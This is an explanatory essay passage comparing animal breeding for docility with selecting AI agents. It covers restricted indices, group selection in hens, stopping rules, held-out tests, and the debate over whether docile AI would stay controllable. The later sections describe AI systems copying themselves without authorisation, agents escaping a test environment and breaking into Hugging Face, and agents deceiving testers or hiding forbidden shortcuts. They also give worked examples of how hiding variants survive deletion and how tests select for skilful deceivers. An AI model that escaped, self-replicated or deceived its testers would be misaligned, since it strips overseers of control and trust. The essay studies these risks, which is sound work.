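When a control population shows that selection is changing a trait that should have stayed the same, the breeder can include that trait in the score, score whole groups, select less strictly, or set a point at which selection stops. Each option reduces progress, takes time or costs money. Most of the evidence comes from farm animals and laboratory mice.

### Selecting on several traits at once

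A selection index is a weighted sum of an individual's scores on several traits, and the breeder keeps the individuals with the highest sums. In a restricted index, the breeder chooses the weights so that the predicted change in one trait is zero. Kempthorne and Nordskog were the first to propose such restrictions, according to *Evaluation criterion for response to selection with constraint*.

In the docility example, the G matrix (the variances and covariance of the breeding values) is [[36, −15], [−15, 25]], and both observed scores have a standard deviation of 10. Assume that the observed scores are uncorrelated and that the breeder keeps the top 20%, so i = 1.4. If docility has a weight of 1 and exploration a weight of w, the index has a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 + w²), and the predicted changes are

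- docility: 1.4 × (36 − 15w) / (10 × √(1 + w²))
- exploration: 1.4 × (−15 + 25w) / (10 × √(1 + w²))

Exploration stays the same when 25w = 15, so w = 0.6. Docility then rises by 1.4 × 27 / 11.66 = 3.24 points a generation instead of 5.04. The gain is 36% smaller because the breeder has to reject some of the most docile animals for exploring too little.

| Weight on exploration | Change in docility | Change in exploration |
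|---|---|---|
| −0.42 | +5.46 | −3.28 |
| 0 | +5.04 | −2.10 |
| 0.3 | +4.22 | −1.01 |
| 0.6 | +3.24 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.08 | +0.99 |

A weight of 0.3 on exploration halves the loss of exploration and reduces the gain in docility by 16%, which may be a better compromise. A negative weight raises docility fastest, because animals that explore little are more likely to carry genes for docility. A program that used every available measurement to raise docility as fast as possible would therefore increase the loss of exploration, unless its objective also included a value for exploration.

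The right weight depends on the genetic correlation, which breeders often know only roughly. If the correlation is −0.25 or −0.75 instead of −0.5, a weight of 0.6 will make exploration rise or fall by 0.9 points a generation. *Effects of selection for independent changes*, a study of body weight in mice, describes an earlier experiment in which Abplanalp and colleagues built an index on an assumed correlation of 0.8. Their selected lines later gave estimates of 0.5 and 1.0, and a recalculation gave 0.6.

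A restriction also leaves less inherited variation for selection to act on. The usable share is 1 − r(G)², which is 75% for a genetic correlation of −0.5 and 19% for −0.9. More restrictions reduce it further. If docility had a genetic correlation of −0.5 with each of several traits that were genetically independent of one another, keeping two of those traits unchanged would leave 50% of the inherited variation in docility, three would leave 25%, and four would leave none.

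How much a restriction reduces gain also depends on whether the breeder would have wanted the change it prevents. *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection* compares restricted and unrestricted indices for two traits. The expected gain in total value was 13.5% higher with the unrestricted index when the traits were negatively correlated, and 112.2% higher when they were positively correlated, because the restriction then excludes the individuals that are best for both.

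Setting a separate cut-off for each trait is simpler than using an index but can fail when the traits are closely linked. In *Effects of selection for independent changes*, experimenters used cut-offs to try to raise mice's five-week weight while limiting change in their ten-week weight, and got no demonstrable response. When they tried to lower five-week weight in the same way, the mice became lighter at both ages.

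Eisen (1993), in *Multitrait restricted and desired gains selection indices designed to change growth*, used a restricted index to breed heavier mice without changing the weight of a fat pad. The experiment had replicate lines and randomly bred controls. The index score had a realised heritability of 0.65, higher than estimates from the starting population. The score therefore responded well to selection, but a breeder would still have to weigh the fat pads to know whether their weight had changed.

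### Selecting whole cages of hens

A breeder using an index has to know which trait needs protecting. Scoring a whole group can reduce some harmful behaviour without anyone measuring that behaviour, because an animal that gains by hurting its neighbours lowers the group's score.

Hens with untrimmed beaks sometimes peck their cagemates to death. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment that began in 1982 with White Leghorns. Muir housed the daughters of each rooster together and kept or rejected the whole family according to its survival and egg production. Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%, mostly by the third generation, and average survival rose from 169 to 348 days. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, while egg weight did not change. Longer lives account for most of the extra eggs, since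 a hen laying at the original rate of 52 eggs per 100 days would lay 181 in 348 days.

Muir's unselected control hens lived one to a cage, where they could not peck each other, and 9.1% of them died in the sixth generation. This control therefore could not show how much deaths in the shared cages would have changed without selection. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) reports a later comparison of three lines, all kept in 12-hen cages. By 58 weeks, 20% of the group-selected hens had died, compared with 54% of the control hens and 89% of hens from a commercial line. Selection had therefore greatly reduced deaths, although the 34-percentage-point gap between selected and control hens is smaller than the 59-point fall across generations.

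The commercial line came from the same stock as the control, but its breeders had spent 20 more years selecting for output in one-hen cages. It laid more eggs than the other lines when each hen lived alone, but the group-selected line laid the most in 12-hen cages. Muir and colleagues conclude that continued individual selection made the commercial hens fare worse in groups. This is plausible, because selection among hens housed alone cannot act against pecking. But there was only one line of each kind, so genetic drift may have contributed to the difference.

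Group selection made the birds less aggressive only in some situations. In the behavioural part of *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Craig and Muir (1996) observed that selected hens fought less than control hens in their 12-hen home cages, and commercial hens fought most. In contests between two birds, selected and control hens did not differ in aggression, but selected males were more aggressive than control males and tended to dominate them. Selection had tested only hens in the cages, so aggression between males could not lower a family's score. Selected and control hens were usually about equally fearful.

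The selected hens also tolerated heat better. Hester, Muir and colleagues (1996) tested whether the hens would cope better with stress in general, in the part of *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* on heat and cold. In shared cages, fewer of the selected hens died in the heat than of the other two lines, according to Muir and colleagues.

Choosing whole families makes inbreeding rise faster, because the next generation's parents are more closely related. The benefit may also disappear when breeders cross lines, as commercial egg producers often do. Muir and colleagues cite a preliminary result in which the offspring of a group-selected line and a commercial line had levels of deaths and aggression closer to those of the commercial line. If that result holds, breeders would need to select both parent lines for how they behave in groups.

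### Inherited effects on other animals

An indirect genetic effect is the effect of one animal's genes on another animal's performance. In hens, some genes affect how well a hen survives being pecked, and others affect how much she pecks. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, call these the direct and social effects. In a group of n animals,

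total breeding value = direct effect + (n − 1) × social effect

Suppose a hen in a nine-hen cage has genes that add 20 days to her own life but take 5 days from each of her eight cagemates. Her total breeding value is 20 − (8 × 5) = −20 days. Selection on individual survival would favour her genes, so the average hen would die sooner.

Housing relatives together helps because a hen that pecks others then harms birds that share many of her genes, which lowers her family's scores. Ellen and colleagues calculated the expected change in survival for crossbred hens, in which the direct and social effects are negatively correlated. They expressed the change in days per generation, for a selection intensity of 1.

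| What the breeder scores | Unrelated cagemates | Half-sisters | Full sisters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hen's own survival | −8.1 | 0 | +8.1 |
| The cage's average survival | +10.5 | +17.5 | +24.1 |

An experiment with Japanese quail supports the prediction about relatives. Researchers used the same method to select individual birds for weight at 43 days in two populations, one housed in family groups and the other in random groups. Weight rose ten times as fast in the family groups, and fewer birds died (6.6% against 8.5%), although the researchers had not selected for survival.

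Results under commercial conditions were less consistent. Ellen and colleagues describe six generations in which breeders kept candidates in individual cages and selected them by how long their group-housed relatives survived. In the three generations that included lines selected for long and short survival, survival differed between the lines by 26 to 29 days. The long-survival line lived 13 days longer than unselected hens in the first generation, 12 days less in the fifth and 19 days longer in the sixth. Selection for survival also made its hens less fearful and less reactive to restraint, traits that other breeders select for directly.

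In pigs, Camerlink and colleagues chose parents whose genes were estimated to help or hinder the growth of their penmates, while keeping the parents' direct effects on growth the same. After one generation, the two groups of offspring were expected to differ in growth by 14 grams a day, but they grew equally fast. This may be because the expected difference was small, or because the researchers took measures to limit harmful biting. The pigs with the more favourable social effects still bit ears less, damaged tails less and fought less when they rejoined familiar penmates after a day with strangers. But they fought as much as the others when first mixed with strangers, so selection may have changed how they handled stress more than how aggressive they were.

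Estimating direct and social effects separately requires records from roughly 250 to 500 groups, and it is impossible if all the animals in each group are equally related. A breeder who needs only the total breeding value can avoid estimating the two effects separately by housing complete families together. Neither method has solved the problem of large flocks, where nobody knows which birds interact.

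### Slower selection and larger populations

Selecting less strictly shrinks the side effect and the gain in the same proportion. Both responses are proportional to the selection intensity, i, so exploration still falls by about 0.42 points for each point that docility rises. Weaker selection does give the breeder more time to notice harm, and it keeps more parents.

Keeping more animals as parents slows the gain in docility but can reduce the total drift by the time the line reaches the same level. If a breeder tests 200 animals a generation and keeps the top half instead of the top fifth, the selection intensity falls from 1.40 to 0.80, and the gain that took five generations now takes about nine. But there are 100 parents instead of 40. If the effective population size equals the number of parents, the line loses about 4.4% of its genetic variation over the nine generations, compared with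 6.1% over the original five.

Enlarging the population while selecting just as strictly also reduces drift, which helps when an unwanted change goes in different directions in replicate lines. It does little to limit a change that recurs in all of them, because it leaves correlated responses as they were.

Commercial breeding has been getting faster. According to Muir and colleagues, genomic selection, which predicts breeding values from DNA markers, cut the generation time in one laying-hen programme from two years to about six months. Shorter generations raise inbreeding per year and leave breeders less time to notice side effects. The predictions also lose accuracy quickly once selection starts, so breeders have to keep measuring new animals.

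### More measurements and a rule for stopping

Muir and colleagues argue that breeders should record welfare directly, because poultry programmes rarely measure it and often define it poorly. A single measure can mislead. In one comparison, the heart rates of a flighty strain of birds returned to normal sooner after a disturbance than those of a docile strain, which may mean that the docile birds were too frightened to move. Another team bred lines with high and low hormone responses to social conflict, but the lines responded alike to a non-social stressor.

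Breeding companies therefore score several behaviours. In WATTAgNet's *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments*, a breeder named O'Sullivan notes that birds can react strongly to strangers and still have perfect feathers. The companies also test groups of each rooster's offspring on different farms, because some families do well in one kind of housing but badly in another.

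Measuring a trait protects it only if someone acts on the results. A stopping rule sets in advance how much each trait may change and what happens when a line exceeds the limit. Suppose a breeder will accept a loss of at most 5 points on an exploration score and compares 100 selected animals with 100 controls each generation. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10, the 95% interval around the difference between the group means is about ±2.8 points, ignoring drift.

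A breeder who stops when the loss might exceed the limit will lose less than one who waits until it clearly does. If exploration falls by 2.1 points a generation and the estimates match this exactly, a breeder who stops as soon as the interval includes a loss of more than 5 points will stop after two generations, with a loss of 4.2. A breeder who continues until the whole interval lies beyond 5 points will stop after four, with a loss of 8.4. The cautious rule sometimes stops a harmless programme, especially when it is applied to many traits, so the breeder should repeat the measurement on new animals before abandoning a line.

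Stopping selection does not reverse the change. To undo it, a developer can restore an earlier agent exactly from a stored copy, while an animal breeder needs frozen semen or embryos, or has to select in the opposite direction.

### Tests that never decide reproduction

A held-out test never influences which individuals reproduce, so traits that merely raise its score gain no advantage. In the hen experiment, the contests between pairs of birds served as a held-out test, because they revealed aggressive males that the cage scores could not show.

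This conflicts with using an index. Adding exploration to the index protects the exploration score, but a high score is then no longer reliable evidence that the animals explore more in general. A breeder can use two different tests of the same trait, such as exploration of a new cage for selection and of an open field as the held-out test.

Choosing among finished lines by their held-out scores is also selection. If five lines are equally good and measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be 2.3 points too high on average. A further test not used in the choice would give a fair estimate of the chosen line's performance.

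### Remedies for AI agents

Experiments with artificial agents support some of these remedies. Scoring groups produced high group payoffs in Wang and colleagues' simulated games, and it favoured useful signals over deceptive ones in Floreano and colleagues' robot colonies. Czempin and Gleave found that game-playing agents were harder to exploit after practising against a larger population of opponents. For language models, the evidence concerns training rather than selection. For example, researchers reduced broad misbehaviour by blocking a few internal directions during fine-tuning.

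Software also allows a stricter version of the family cage, because a developer can test an agent only with copies of itself. Under Ellen and colleagues' equations, selection on individual scores then always improves the average, since an agent that exploits its groupmates lowers the scores of its own copies. However, agents that recognise their copies could cooperate with them and still exploit strangers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes evaluating agents against varied partners, designing their environments with selection in mind, and simulating selection pressures.

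Pricing both accuracy and token use is also only a proposal. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest it as a follow-up to their arithmetic markets, where charging for tokens alone led to short, mostly wrong answers. Their published averages allow a rough estimate of the prices needed. The table assumes a charge of one unit per token plus a fine for each wrong answer.

| Average agent at the end of | Tokens per answer | Correct answers | Cost per question, fine of 200 | Cost per question, fine of 500 |
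|---|---|---|---|---|
| The market that charged for tokens | 160 | 10% | 340 | 610 |
| The market that fined wrong answers | 443 | 94% | 455 | 473 |

With a fine of 200, the agents that are usually wrong still have lower costs and would tend to spread. The more accurate agents have the advantage only if the fine exceeds about 337 units. Both kinds would lose money at the original payment of 100 per answer, so the payment would have to rise too. A mixed market might also produce other kinds of prompts, such as ones that keep the essential working and drop the rest.

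This remedy requires someone to check the answers, which Pilgrim and colleagues note is impossible in some fields and neglected in others. A developer who can check only one answer in 20 could make the fine 20 times as large to keep the average penalty the same. But an agent with 1,000 units would then go bankrupt the first time a checker caught a mistake, so survival would depend more on luck.

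## Judging whether selection for docility would hold in more capable AI

None of the experiments described so far selected language-model agents for docility, so people use animal breeding to argue about whether docility would last in much more capable AI. Some find the comparison reassuring, because breeders have made many animals calmer and easier to manage. Others reply that no breeder has tried to produce an animal cleverer than people. They also disagree about who controls the reproduction of AI systems, whether more capable systems are harder to control, and whether an agent that is docile in tests stays docile elsewhere.

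### Breeding people to accept correction

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), applied the analogy to humans in an exchange under Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2018 post *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to be very hard to control, starts by arguing that natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants but did not make this people's goal. People have hundreds of smaller goals instead, and many use contraception. Similarly, he expects that if current training methods push a system towards some result hard enough to make it generally intelligent, the system will not have that result as its explicit goal.

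Christiano answered that natural selection made no attempt to prevent this. A developer can train an AI on situations created to make the intended goal conflict with other goals, or to make the AI seem unwatched. He thought training an AI for corrigibility (readiness to accept correction) was closer to breeding an animal for docility than to instilling a precise goal. He saw a reasonable chance that people could breed "docile superhumans" with methods they already have.

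In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano set limits on this claim. He thought people bred for corrigibility and friendliness would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. He expected the breeding to fail eventually, but plausibly only far beyond current human abilities if the smartest of the friendly people ran it carefully and continuously. In the same post, he wrote that there was a good chance powerful AI would deliberately disempower humanity.

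The tame foxes and rats have stayed tame for dozens of generations under continued selection. But both stayed within the ordinary abilities of their species, and the experimenters were always far cleverer than the animals, so these experiments don't show what happens when the selected population becomes cleverer than its breeders. Christiano's proposal avoids a sudden gap by letting each generation oversee a slightly more capable one, but then any mistake can pass down the chain. If each handover had a 1% chance of putting an unfriendly overseer in charge, the chance of at least one such mistake in 50 handovers would be about 40%.

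Yudkowsky's other objection in the exchange is that a selected agent might also do things its developer didn't test for. A developer can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Similarly, a test for docility can confirm that an agent accepts correction without revealing what other traits came with it. In people, for instance, selection against hot tempers might leave planned aggression unchanged.

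Christiano agreed that this problem is hard. One proposed remedy is an overseer that is more capable than the agent and can inspect its reasoning. Fox breeders were more capable than their foxes but could not inspect the foxes' reasoning. Another proposed remedy is to search for situations in which the agent would behave badly.

### Whether training is more precise than breeding

Gradient training has some advantages over breeding. A breeder has to wait for a suitable animal to appear and then accept all its other traits, while gradient training adjusts every weight in response to each example. A large language model has also learned concepts such as human welfare from text, and training can link the model's behaviour to those concepts, whereas a dog's genes contain no description of what people want from a dog.

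These advantages should reduce the spread of accidental traits, such as a founder's quirks passed on through a population of prompts. They help less when the score is wrong, because both methods exploit errors in the score, and the more precise one may do so faster. A model can also represent a value without acting on it. Precise training can still have broad effects, as when models fine-tuned on insecure code began to misbehave on unrelated subjects.

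### Domesticated AI and feral AI

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich defend the breeding analogy against a 2023 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks argues that companies and governments will hand more and more decisions to AI to beat their rivals, and that the agents they adopt will tend to be "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". He treats competition between developers as a form of natural selection, which he says usually produces selfish creatures.

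Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but deny that selfishness follows. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has regained that control. Domestic animals have the traits their breeders favour, which for many kinds of dog included meekness and obedience. Dogs that attack people are often killed or kept from breeding. AI systems are still domesticated in this sense, because developers decide which ones to copy, alter and release. Developers also have reasons to discard any that seem deceitful or power-seeking.

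They also point out that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the security failures that the Lockerbie bombing exposed helped bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards. These examples depend on customers or regulators noticing danger and punishing the companies responsible. Airline customers are themselves at risk when they fly, but the people harmed by a disobedient AI agent may not be its customers.

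Müller, Steels and Szathmáry raised several objections in their April 2026 paper on evolvable AI (AI that can undergo Darwinian evolution). Their main objection is that breeders selected traits that did not affect people's ability to control the organisms' reproduction, while developers will probably select AI for cognitive ability, which may erode that control, according to a figure caption published by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. They also argue that many people shape a model after its release. A company may select for docility, but platforms may later select for engagement and criminals for the ability to attack.

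In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that selection by many breeders is still breeding. Thousands of people shaped medieval dogs and crops, often without meaning to, and their varied tastes made the lineages less likely to all develop in the same direction. An AI that criminals select for attacks reflects the criminals' intentions. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a short version of Boudry's argument in July 2026, with a response from the three researchers.

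Part of this dispute is about what "domesticated" means. If it means only that people control reproduction, a military drone selected for killing is domesticated, as Boudry and Friederich themselves acknowledge. Human control of reproduction makes a spontaneous drive for survival less likely, but it does not make an AI docile, except perhaps towards its breeder.

### Who controls reproduction

In ecosystem scenarios, where nobody sets the criteria for selection, there is fairly clear evidence that exploitative strategies can evolve. Tierra, a simulation built more than 30 years ago, let self-copying programs compete for memory and processing time. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* recounts that parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying themselves and used nearby programs instead. Resistant hosts evolved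 next, then parasites of the parasites, though nobody had written any of these strategies into the programs.

It is less clear how close current AI is to such a scenario. In their April paper, Müller and colleagues describe the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards it. This system uses a language model to rewrite a coding agent, tests each new version and keeps useful ones as possible parents of later versions. Boudry answers that people still set the criteria because they chose the coding tests. Both descriptions are accurate. Control comes in degrees, and here the developers chose how to score the agents but left the system to find changes that raised the score.

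Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite newer experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited weaknesses in other computers to do so without authorisation. They say this copying could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin, though it is not yet a consequence of evolution. Evolution also needs variation, which a system would supply if it rewrote its prompt or code with each copy.

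Their argument about escape is strongest once such copying has begun. Suppose a clean-up operation deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only half the copies of a variant that hides well, and the survivors then copy themselves back to the original number. If the variant starts as one copy in 10,000, its share rises to 0.5% after one operation, 20% after two and 93% after three. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the researchers therefore want humans to have complete central control over AI reproduction.

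This calculation does not apply if a developer makes every new copy from an approved original and escaped copies cannot reproduce. A copy that evades deletion then leaves no descendants, so its ability to hide cannot spread.

Animal breeders rarely have such complete control, because an animal chosen as a parent may still have few young. *Evolution of Peromyscus leucopus Mice in Response to a Captive Environment* reports an experiment in which breeders selected white-footed mice for "docility", defined as less repetitive flipping and gnawing. Flipping almost vanished within five generations, but reproduction fell markedly. In two populations without this selection, flipping increased until the mice spent a third to half of their active time on it. Mice that flipped more also had more offspring, though flipping may not have been the reason.

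The breeders therefore overcame strong natural selection in the opposite direction, but only while they kept selecting and accepted fewer young. A developer might likewise keep an AI docile by accepting some loss of usefulness. Müller and colleagues mention this trade-off between usefulness and controllability in their reply. If so, Hendrycks's argument about competition matters a great deal, because a company that fears its rivals may stop accepting the loss.

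Full control of reproduction does not guarantee good results either. Commercial hen breeders controlled every mating, yet hens from one of their lines died far more often in shared cages than unselected hens did. Genetic drift may have contributed, but the hens illustrate how breeders under commercial pressure can unintentionally produce harmful animals.

It is also unclear whether an AI would stay docile after people lost control of it. A reader of Boudry's essay argues that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, so a feral AI might keep much of its docility, but the reader gives no figures. Dogs that live near people may also benefit from being friendly, whereas an AI that people were trying to delete would benefit from avoiding them.

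Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the breeder and ecosystem categories useful but too vague for regulators. They propose measurable thresholds for when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to need controls on copying. The mouse and hen experiments suggest that these thresholds should also cover selection that continues inside a controlled population.

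### Whether more capable agents are harder to control

Müller and colleagues predict what breeders would call a negative genetic correlation between capability and controllability. Loss of control would not be inevitable, because developers can select for both traits. Suppose the traits have equally variable breeding values and a genetic correlation of −0.5. The matrix equation then implies that controllability holds steady if selection on it is half as strong as selection on capability. Capability rises 75% as fast as it would if the developer ignored controllability. With a correlation of −0.9, selection on controllability has to be 90% as strong as selection on capability, and capability rises only 19% as fast.

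Nobody has measured this correlation in AI, and none of the animal experiments described here selected for cognitive ability and then measured docility. But the experiments that selected for tameness give some indirect evidence, because a genetic correlation has the same sign whichever trait the breeder selects. If cleverness and tameness had a strong negative genetic correlation, selecting for tameness should have made animals worse at solving problems. The tests of gaze-following in foxes and learning in chicks show little sign of this, though the animals' calmness may have hidden a loss of ability.

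The digital experiments leave the same gap, because Schossau and colleagues selected agents for measures of cognition but gave them no instructions to obey. Other simulations suggest that added ability can support either cooperation or exploitation, since McNally and colleagues' networks used memory for both.

Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which programmers improved for decades, until they far surpassed the best human players, without making them harder to control. This shows that skill in one domain need not bring disobedience. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board. Boudry and Friederich note that it lacks situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and how people train it. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that have it, so chess programs are weak evidence about more capable AI.

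Boudry also cites Will Rinehart's argument that newer models score better on alignment tests because competition to release models rewards better alignment tools. If so, developers have raised capability and tested alignment together, which fits the calculation above. But developers were working to improve both, so this does not show that the two are positively correlated. It also does not show that the models behave equally well in situations the tests left out.

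The deeper disagreement is about why an AI would resist control at all. Boudry holds that a desire for survival or dominance must come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The main rival view is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay switched on and acquire resources. For example, the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that a robot cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry says this argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. *The Selfish Machine?* leaves the argument aside, so its case against evolved selfishness does not rule out disobedience that arises from instrumental convergence.

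In *What Does AI Want?*, a rejoinder to the July reply, Boudry says that current systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them and do nothing unless asked. Readers objected, citing the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents left an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents took part. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

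This incident shows that agents can break important limits while working on a task someone gave them, so whether an AI has animal-like goals matters less for control than Boudry suggests. The incident does not show that the agents had evolved selfish drives, and nobody had bred them as a population for docility.

### Whether docility in tests continues outside them

Müller and colleagues also argue that as AI becomes more complex, developers will be able to judge it only by its behaviour, not by how it works inside. Tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. If an agent passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million uses would lead to about 3,000 failures.

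Boudry replies that animal breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. This is true but only partly reassuring. Boudry and Friederich mention that domestic potatoes have often turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. A farmer who grows one bad crop can return to an older variety, but a widely copied AI agent could fail in many places before anyone noticed.

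Rats selected for calmness on one test were also calmer in other situations, but mice selected on one test defended their territory as readily as before. Breeders can therefore expect docility to carry over to some situations, but they have to check which ones.

A capable AI may recognise that it is being tested, a difficulty that animal experiments cannot address. In the 2022 post, Christiano accepts that at some level of capability, AIs with very different motives would all perform well in training, because good performance preserves their influence. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish and situationally aware agent would try to subvert its own domestication, but they consider the argument nearly circular, because the agent must already be selfish to have a reason to deceive.

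An agent could also deceive testers for unselfish reasons. If it wants only to finish its assigned work, it could hide a forbidden shortcut because it expects a tester to stop it. Deceptive behaviour can even evolve in agents with no motives at all. The digital organisms mentioned earlier evolved to behave differently in a test environment, even though humans supervised them and controlled their reproduction.

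Boudry doubts that apparent deception in language models is real deception, because the models learned from human writing and will continue a story about a deceitful machine in the expected way. Boudry adds that a deployed model gains no offspring by deceiving anyone, and that developers retrain models when they find deception. Retraining should make deception rarer, but it removes only the deception that developers detect.

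In a hypothetical group of 100 candidate agents, 80 are honest, 15 deceive clumsily and five deceive skilfully. A test that removes 90% of the clumsy deceivers and 10% of the skilful ones leaves, on average, 80 honest agents, 1.5 clumsy deceivers and 4.5 skilful ones. The proportion of deceivers falls from 20% to 7%, but the skilful share of those deceivers rises from 25% to 75%, so the remaining dishonesty is harder to find.

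Selection for capability can make this worse. This example treats docility in tests and docility outside them as two traits, as breeders do with a trait measured in two environments. The developer selects for docility in tests and for capability, with a selection gradient of 0.1 on each, and cannot observe docility outside tests. All three traits have a breeding-value variance of 25. The invented genetic correlations are 0.4 between the two kinds of docility, 0.3 between capability and docility in tests, and −0.5 between capability and docility outside them.

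| Trait | Change due to selection on tested docility | Change due to selection on capability | Total change per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | +0.75 | +2.5 | +3.25 |
| Docility in tests | +2.5 | +0.75 | +3.25 |
| Docility outside tests | +1.0 | −1.25 | −0.25 |

The developer would see docility in the tests and capability improve together while docility outside the tests slowly declined. If the correlation between docility inside and outside the tests were 0.6 instead of 0.4, docility outside them would rise by 0.25 points a generation. The result therefore depends on this correlation, which nobody has estimated for a population of AI agents.

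The evidence is thin, and the two sides also disagree about how to act. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against serious harm. Boudry objects that delaying a technology also does harm, citing the deaths from air pollution that followed opposition to nuclear power, but accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special caution. Both sides support banning the release of self-replicating AI agents. If some escaped anyway, Boudry would use docile AIs to hunt them down, but this defence would depend on docility lasting in highly capable systems.
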